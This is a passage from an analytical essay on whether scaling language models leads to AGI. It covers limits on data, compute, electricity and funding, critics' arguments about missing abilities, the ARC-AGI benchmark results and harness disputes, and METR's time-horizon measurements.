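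where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of readings after the first, and R\* is about 15. Four readings are worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen are worth about 10.5 times. No number of readings is worth more than 16 times. They also found that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of text, even for tasks in ordinary language.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) report less encouraging results. They found that a second reading is nearly as good as new text, but at around 20 tokens per parameter the average value of a repeated token drops to half after about five readings. Of the runs with repeated text that they could compare with a single reading, about a quarter produced a worse model, which the formula above does not allow. Their fitted curves imply that, with a fixed supply of text, five or six readings give the best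 possible model and any further computing power makes it worse. If that held for 100 trillion distinct tokens, the largest useful run would take about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a little under half of Epoch AI's projection. However, their models had at most 2 billion parameters, and Muennighoff and colleagues expected that standard techniques against memorisation could prevent the harm from repetition.

Other kinds of data are plentiful but of uncertain value. Villalobos and colleagues put the world's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, and judged that these would not prevent a shortage. A year later, Epoch AI said in *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more. How much video adds depends on how many tokens each second is worth, and on whether training on it improves a model's reasoning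 as much as training on text does. Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps a quadrillion tokens each, but using them would violate users' privacy. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that even using this data would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

### Text written by models

In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly writing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The objection to training new models on such text is model collapse, the decline in quality that researchers see when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. If one web page in 10,000 covers some rare subject, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 10,000 new pages, there is a 37% chance that none of them covers the subject. If the next model trains only on those pages, neither it nor its successors can learn the subject.

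According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when developers train only on synthetic data, and the main protection is to keep a high enough share of real data in every generation. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives a stronger theoretical result, that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. If this applied to real training, models trained on web data could stop improving, because developers can hardly keep every AI-written page out of that data.

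The largest experiment does not support anything so drastic. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rewritten more clearly or turned into questions and answers. When these pages made up a third of a large dataset, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone. Training only on these pages gave no advantage over web text. Training only on textbooks that a model had written from scratch gave worse results than web text, and mixtures containing those textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts.

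These results suggest that synthetic text can extend the supply of human-written text but not replace it. A model that rewrites a page is mostly rewording facts that a person put there. Kang and colleagues tested only a single generation, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and larger models tolerated synthetic text less well.

The case for synthetic data is stronger where a program can check it. If a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs and a checker keeps the 20 that are valid, those 20 contain information that the model could not have supplied reliably without the checker. Reinforcement learning works on the same principle. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train the reasoning of its R1 model, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while attempting them. This training requires far less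 human text, but it does require hard problems with checkable answers. Programming and mathematics have many such problems, while law, management and most laboratory work have few. Gains in one subject do not reliably carry over to others, so reinforcement learning eases the data shortage more in some subjects than in others.

### How much computing power developers use

Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it with the 6ND rule if they know the model's size and the number of training tokens. Otherwise they can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. For example, a hypothetical run on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would use about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it ran at 40% of full speed for 100 days. When developers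 release too little information for either method, Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training computing power it knows. Estimates based on test scores assume that scores rise with computing power, so they cannot also be used as evidence that scores do.

The Decoder's account of the 2030 projection implies that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as much. It also estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

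It is unclear whether that growth continued into 2026. Growth of five times a year would have brought the largest run to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run at that date. No comparable public estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for what is "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model, but this is one writer's guess. The companies may have trained much larger models without saying so, or they may have used their chips for something else.

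According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the hundredfold steps between earlier GPT models. Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less training computing power than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier to general disappointment. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. That counts against the narrow claim that making models larger is enough, but it is weak evidence of a plateau. Reinforcement learning was new and cheap in 2025, so a company could have moved its chips to it because they improved models more there.

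Spending explains most of the growth in training computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these increase the computing power used in training 5.2-fold a year.

The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year, while that of newly sold AI chips grows only about 2.5-fold, so the largest runs must take an ever larger share. *AI in 2030* estimates that such a run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it is under way, and expects that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. If runs kept growing fivefold a year, a single run would occupy every AI chip in the world within five years. Growth at the recent rate must therefore end by about 2030 unless chip production speeds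 up.

Until then, the leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows by outbidding others for it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, for all purposes, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Developers have also used more computing power per model by training for longer, but Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months is not worthwhile, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Run length has been growing 1.4-fold a year, so if it stopped growing, the fivefold annual growth in training computing power would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

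### Data centres, electricity and memory

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest known AI data centre, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of full speed, it would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Finishing in nine months would require about 21 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, one site could reach 21 million in early 2029, though the Hyperion forecast implies slower growth. Developers can also spread a run over several sites. Needing 21 million H100-equivalents is a lot but not absurd, since Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

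Electricity may be harder to find. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest training run of 2030 would draw about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power stations can produce. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the combined demand of all AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts. Building a gigawatt site takes about two years, but connecting it to the grid can take longer. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, an Italian report on research by the credit rating agency Moody's, says that a connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European centres. Developers of several American projects therefore plan to generate their own power.

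Moody's also found that buyers have already reserved nearly all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. To run a model quickly, a company must hold its parameters in memory close to the processors. At one byte per parameter, the parameters alone of the 41-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fill the memory of more than 500 H100s. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that Nvidia's systems will not be able to serve models with tens of trillions of parameters competitively until 2028 or 2029. This is a forum writer's judgement, but the constraint is real, because a company gains little from training a model that it cannot afford to offer to customers.

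Developers need the same chips to train models and to serve customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. A developer without enough chips for both must choose between selling its current model and training the next one.

### Who pays

Spending forecasts differ mainly because they cover different companies. Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave to spend more than $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. ICICI Bank research described in NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* leaves out CoreWeave and puts the totals for those years at $729 billion and $1.069 trillion. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* replaces CoreWeave with SpaceX.

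The companies can no longer pay for all this spending from their earnings. According to ICICI Bank, capital spending took a little over a third of the five largest companies' operating cash flow in 2018–2021 and 45% in 2022–2025. The bank expects it to take 90% in 2026 and 104% in 2027. S&P Global Ratings expects all six companies on its list to spend more cash than they generate in both years, and not to recover until 2029. Moody's counts about $770 billion of debt at the five largest companies in mid-2026, and a further $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which the debt figure excludes, including data-centre leases that have not yet begun.

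Investors disagree about how risky this borrowing is. City AM's *Big Tech's AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* reported in January 2026 that the extra interest Oracle had to offer over government bonds rose by more than 0.75 percentage points after it sold $18 billion of debt. But in the same article, John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson says that if AI fails, the companies' shares will suffer but their debt will probably remain very solid. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, argues that credit may determine how fast AI advances. He runs a bond business at Invesco, so he knows the subject well but may overrate lenders' influence.

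Scaling can stall for lack of money even without a crash. ICICI Bank expects spending to level off at about $1.2 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. If it does, the computing power that companies buy each year will grow only as fast as chips improve, which is about 1.5-fold a year on recent trends. Individual training runs could grow faster for a while by using a larger share of that computing power, but the 3.5-fold annual growth in their cost could not last long. Most of these forecasts also depend on revenue. S&P Global Ratings generally assumes that AI revenue will accelerate in 2028, and a disappointing generation of models before then could deter lenders even if chips and electricity were still available.

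### How far better methods can make up the difference

Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, a gain called algorithmic efficiency. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.3. Over four years, the central estimate amounts to a 40-fold saving, but the interval runs from 2.5-fold to about 1,600-fold. Progress would slow sharply at the low end once inputs stopped growing, and at the high end better methods would contribute more than the fivefold growth in computing power does now.

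The text shortage therefore looks more manageable. To close the 2.7-fold gap in four years, developers would need to get about 28% more out of each token every year. That is only slightly above the bottom of the range, but not all savings in computing power also reduce the need for data, and Villalobos and colleagues say nobody knows what share does. They still think developers will probably overcome the shortage.

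Efficiency gains help less with limits on chips and money. *AI in 2030* cites evidence that researchers need growing amounts of computing power to discover better algorithms. If so, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as scaling. As with RL, progress that depended on new methods would be poor evidence that scaling alone was enough.

### Which limit comes first

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) treats data as the true limit on scaling, because the web grows roughly linearly while computing power grows exponentially. It also identifies shortages of good code, mathematics, medical data and non-English text. On this account, data begins to limit scaling when developers exhaust public text, around 2028. Epoch AI instead projected in 2024 that electricity would run short first, followed by the capacity to make chips, but that both would still allow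 a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Brill suggests that the binding limit may be credit, and rating agencies describe a strain on cash flow beginning in 2026 and 2027.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of scaling. Text is most likely to be the first limit on the scaling described in the narrow claim, since pretraining uses the most text and the substitutes are unproven at the largest scale. Money looks like the earlier limit for the broad claim. Developers have several ways to scale without more human text, but all of them use more computing power, and the companies building that capacity already plan to spend more than they earn.

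## Arguments that language models lack something scale cannot supply

Unlimited data, chips and money would still not produce AGI if the method itself lacked something essential. Several prominent researchers believe that it does, although they disagree about what is missing. They mostly argue that general intelligence requires some ability that training does not produce in a language model of any size.

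If reinforcement learning (RL) or longer reasoning can supply the ability, such an argument defeats only the narrow claim about scaling.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a person or machine predict what an action will do. He reasons that sensible action depends on the ability to make such predictions, that text contains too little about physical cause and effect to teach it, and that a network can become very good at predicting tokens without this ability. If he is right, adding text and parameters will not produce human-level intelligence.

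Transformer illustrates the point with driving. Florida asks learners for 50 hours of supervised practice, while an LLM that has read every driving manual still cannot drive. Waymo's self-driving system, which is not an LLM, does learn from experience, but it has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. (The comparison leaves out the sixteen or so years that a teenager has already spent watching how objects move.)

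LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An LLM predicts the next token, while a JEPA system compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the summary of what comes next. The summary can leave out unpredictable details, such as the flutter of leaves, while keeping the path of an approaching car. A planner could then compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop the idea.

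Early results from world models are modest. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command, but planning with the model still works only for short, specific tasks. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They also need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary chores, and companies now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. LeCun's alternative would therefore also need a great deal of scaling.

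The main reply to his criticism of LLMs is that prediction can force a network to build a world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the board, and the model used that representation to play. Predicting legal moves any other way is hard, because there are far too many possible games to memorise.

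A later study points in the other direction. Researchers trained transformers on driving directions in New York until they predicted each turn almost perfectly, but the networks' internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. These errors matter little on familiar journeys, but they could make a model fail badly when a road closes. Accurate prediction therefore does not show that a model has learned how its world works.

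### Skills and the ability to acquire them

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, locates the gap in learning itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills it did not have. A large stock of existing skills is not evidence of it.
2. Pretraining stores patterns from the training data, and a pretrained model can recombine them only for tasks that resemble that data.
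3. More pretraining therefore adds skills without making the model better at acquiring new ones.

The definition in the first step comes from a 2019 paper, which the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, summarises in *ARC-AGI Series*. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he believes that the industry's focus on ever larger models made it harder to distinguish memorised skill from general intelligence. Chollet (2025) concludes in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reports that he also said on a podcast that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years by drawing the field into LLMs.

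Ilya Sutskever has a similar worry, which is why he thinks the age of scaling has given way to one of research. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practises for 100 and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He concludes that models generalise much worse than people, and that a hundred times more scale would help but not transform them. He still expects computing power to matter, describing the new period as research "with big computers", and his argument doesn't rule out neural networks that learn better.

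Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has pressed a more general version of this argument for over twenty years. He argues that neural networks perform well on cases similar to their training examples but are unreliable on others, because they do not represent abstract rules that hold for every case. More data widens the range of cases they can handle, but in his view some new situations will always fall outside it. He wants developers to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. Yuan Cao, whose company Unreasonable Labs is trying this, compares an LLM to a net that always has holes, however densely one weaves it.

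Marcus's argument is hard to test. If a model solves a problem, a sceptic can say that the training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect, contained something similar. If the model fails, a defender of scaling can say that the next one will succeed. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a related criticism of Marcus's response to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Marcus fairly objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", but Forrester says that Marcus then appealed to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI.

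### Learning on the job

People continue to learn after their education ends, but a model's weights stay frozen once training is finished. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* calls the missing ability continual learning, which would remove the division between training and use. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a user cannot simply tell a model something and expect it to remember. He put AGI about a decade away, partly for this reason.

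The dispute is over whether AGI needs weights that keep changing after training, or whether a model could rely on rereading its own notes. Notes may be enough for a new employee's first week, which is mostly spent learning names, rules and where things are. It is less clear that they could replace years of practice, since reading everything a surgeon has written down does not make someone a surgeon.

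### Trends mistaken for laws

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI, but they did not base this on an ability that language models lack. They argued that people misread scaling laws, which predict a model's loss and not its abilities. Abilities have improved with scale in the past, but no law predicts that this will continue. They added that developers were already near the limit of good training data and that customers wanted smaller, cheaper models.

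They are right that nobody can predict a model's abilities from its loss, and the industry's shift from larger pretraining runs to RL fits their forecast. But their premises do not support such a confident conclusion, because the same uncertainty prevents anyone from predicting that a particular ability will fail to appear. The rest of their argument depends on limits on data and demand, which are practical obstacles that developers can partly work around.

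### The case for scale

Supporters of scaling can answer most of these critics with one argument. Training favours any change to the network that improves its predictions. When there are too many cases to memorise, the most efficient way to predict well is often to model whatever produced the data, as the Othello network did. Much text comes from people reasoning about the world, so a good enough predictor must model some of that reasoning. RL then trains the model on problems where imitation is not enough. The supposedly missing abilities are therefore matters of degree, and more training should improve them.

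Supporters also point out that critics have repeatedly named something language models could not do, and later models have done it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, defended the optimistic reading when many commentators saw a slowdown. A reader, Thane Ruthenis, replied that the rapid progress was "indisputable" but that he was surer than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI. He still gave about a 20% chance that they would scale to something transformative or catastrophic.

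By 2026, some people in the industry thought the question was settled. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes it has reached AGI. He and Huang sell the technology, so their opinions are weak evidence. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind scientist, makes a better point in Transformer, where he suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. If so, a machine might be generally capable without learning as people do.

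The historical evidence is limited because researchers notice a new ability only if they have a test for it. Abilities that are easy to test are also easy to train with reinforcement learning, so the abilities models have gained may be a poor guide to the ones they still lack. A better test would use problems that developers had not seen and be designed in advance by a critic to detect the missing ability, and Chollet's ARC-AGI series comes closest to this.

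### What the ARC-AGI puzzles measure

Each puzzle in the original test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair comes from applying a hidden rule to the first, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might, for example, fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

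Scores on François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). Then in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the official test puzzles were hidden. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that everyone would have to update their intuitions.

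He did not call o3 AGI. In a passage that Willison also quotes, he said that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and predicted that it might score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2. The new puzzles combined several rules or applied them in sequence, and people needed about 300 seconds for each, compared with 30 for the earlier ones. In May 2025, o3 scored 3%. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, presented this as conclusive evidence against the economist Tyler Cowen's description of o3 as AGI.

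The post was reasonable about o3, but the low score was a poor predictor of later results. Before the end of 2025, a competition team from Nvidia reached 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters, by generating practice puzzles and training the model further during the test. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of this improvement probably came from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The hidden puzzles would then no longer be very new to the model. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model only the numbers that ARC uses to represent colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The foundation believes that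 frontier models had learned from ARC data, whether or not their developers intended it.

### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure how a system explores. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The model can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the rules are or what winning involves. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones so that practising on the public set helps less.

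The score rewards learning quickly. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, completing only the first three with human efficiency earns 40%.

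The testers stop a model once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as a typical human. A model that finished every level just within that limit would score roughly 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result at launch, 0.5%, so it must have failed to finish most levels.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two out of ten testers completed each game. A typical person would score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

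| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95% (OpenAI's figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
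| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

### Two scores for one model

A harness is the software that passes each game screen to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because the two harnesses let it remember different things.

In July 2026, OpenAI complained that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

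ARC Prize responded by reporting results under both conditions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness still keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, while the "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same conditions, and says a future AGI ought to manage with notes alone.

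Much of the press coverage mixed up results from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch report compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. It also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning set to "none", 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum.

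Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a further complaint from Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy that developers rerun tests under slightly different conditions until they get the best score. They were commenting on published figures that kept changing. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft announcement and 99.9% at launch. ARC Prize's results list both scores, for different reasoning settings, so OpenAI seems to have picked the highest of six. The choice made little difference here, because all six were above 96%.

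The 62.7% score is fairer for ranking companies, but 99.9% is probably the better figure for deciding whether the ability exists, since the human testers also kept their memories between moves. Memory cannot explain most of the recent progress. Within the standard harness alone, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. With memory, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra nearly completed the harder private ones.

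ARC Prize found that Astra, with its memory features on, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In a separate trial that let it run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. This counts against any strong version of LeCun's claim, because a language model built a working model of an unfamiliar world and planned with it. But that world was a small grid that changed only when Astra moved.

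The foundation does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a narrow range of skills. Their rules are fixed, every game has a definite end, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize had said at launch, before seeing the result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

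The score also measures efficiency only in actions, leaving out money and what the model learned before the test. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 to $18 a game. In a February 2026 post quoted on Hacker News, Chollet warned that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark. ARC Prize does not report whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. If it did, Astra had already learned some of what it appeared to learn quickly during the test.

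### Whether the method changed

Chollet now expects AGI sooner than he did before and says progress has been twice as fast as he predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which draws on The Decoder. In February he expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, but Astra nearly completed it within six months of its launch.

His claim about pretraining has survived, though. As of March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest models without reasoning still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. The large gain came in late 2024, when OpenAI used RL to train models that reason at length before answering. That was a change of method, and Willison doubted at the time whether o3 should even count as an LLM. On this test, the narrow claim failed and the critics were right. (Astra's high score with its reasoning setting at "none" does not rescue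 the narrow claim, because Astra had already been through RL and could still think in its notes.)

The later gains are harder to classify. From o3 to Astra, developers kept the same broad recipe of pretraining, RL and reasoning, and ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from 3% to 95%. If most of the gain came from spending more on that recipe, the critics underestimated the broad claim. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large bets in both pretraining and RL, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from new ideas and how much from extra computing power. OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures, which suggests the company is not relying on the present design alone.

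The foundation's remaining objection is that reasoning models succeed where pretraining has covered the subject and a program can check the answers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on subject knowledge in this way. The ARC-AGI-3 scores weaken that argument less than they appear to, because a game also provides a clear signal when the model completes a level, and much of the work that AGI would have to do provides no such signal.

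Astra's results barely address Karpathy's objection about continual learning. Its memory features helped it carry lessons from one move to the next within a game, but its weights did not change. A test of continual learning would have to measure whether playing a hundred games made a model better at the next one, and whether it retained the lessons a month later.

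## What tests of model capability show

The ARC-AGI-3 results go back only to March 2026. Researchers judge whether progress in general is continuing by using measures that cover many models over several years. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, which created the measure, updated it on 20 November 2026 with harder tasks and some that no program can grade. The report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

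### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people finished a task in one, two and four hours, it would count as a two-hour task. A model then attempts each task six times, with tools, and a program checks whether it succeeded.

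METR next fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths. It completes eight of the half-hour tasks, seven of the one-hour tasks, three of the four-hour tasks and two of the eight-hour tasks. The curve that best fits these success rates crosses 50% at two hours, so METR would report a 50% horizon of two hours, even though none of the tasks takes two hours. The curve crosses 80% at about half an hour.

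A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of similar length and always failed on another third. The people METR timed were also new to each task. An employee who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a newly hired freelancer could do in two hours.

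### Horizons up to the November update

The first five values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
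| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

(In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.)

In the January data, horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024. The doubling time after the November update is reportedly 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase each year. The original estimate of seven months would give a 3.3-fold annual increase.

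The difference between 89 days and 3.6 months is too small to count as a slowdown, because the choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

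The longest tasks were also the weakest part of that suite. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the other 26. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design is not good enough for the importance people attach to it, which seems fair for horizons above eight hours.

METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the best models could by then do nearly everything in the suite. A suite measures a model's horizon well only if it contains plenty of tasks that the model fails. In the invented example, suppose that a better model completes all 20 of the shorter tasks, nine of the four-hour tasks and eight of the eight-hour tasks. Its fitted horizon is about 16 hours, twice the length of the longest task. One more success at eight hours would raise it to about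 34 hours, whereas the same extra success would have raised the first model's horizon only from 2 hours to 2.3.

This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. According to Lee, David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the estimate was very noisy. In May, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer.

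The November update addresses this with tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

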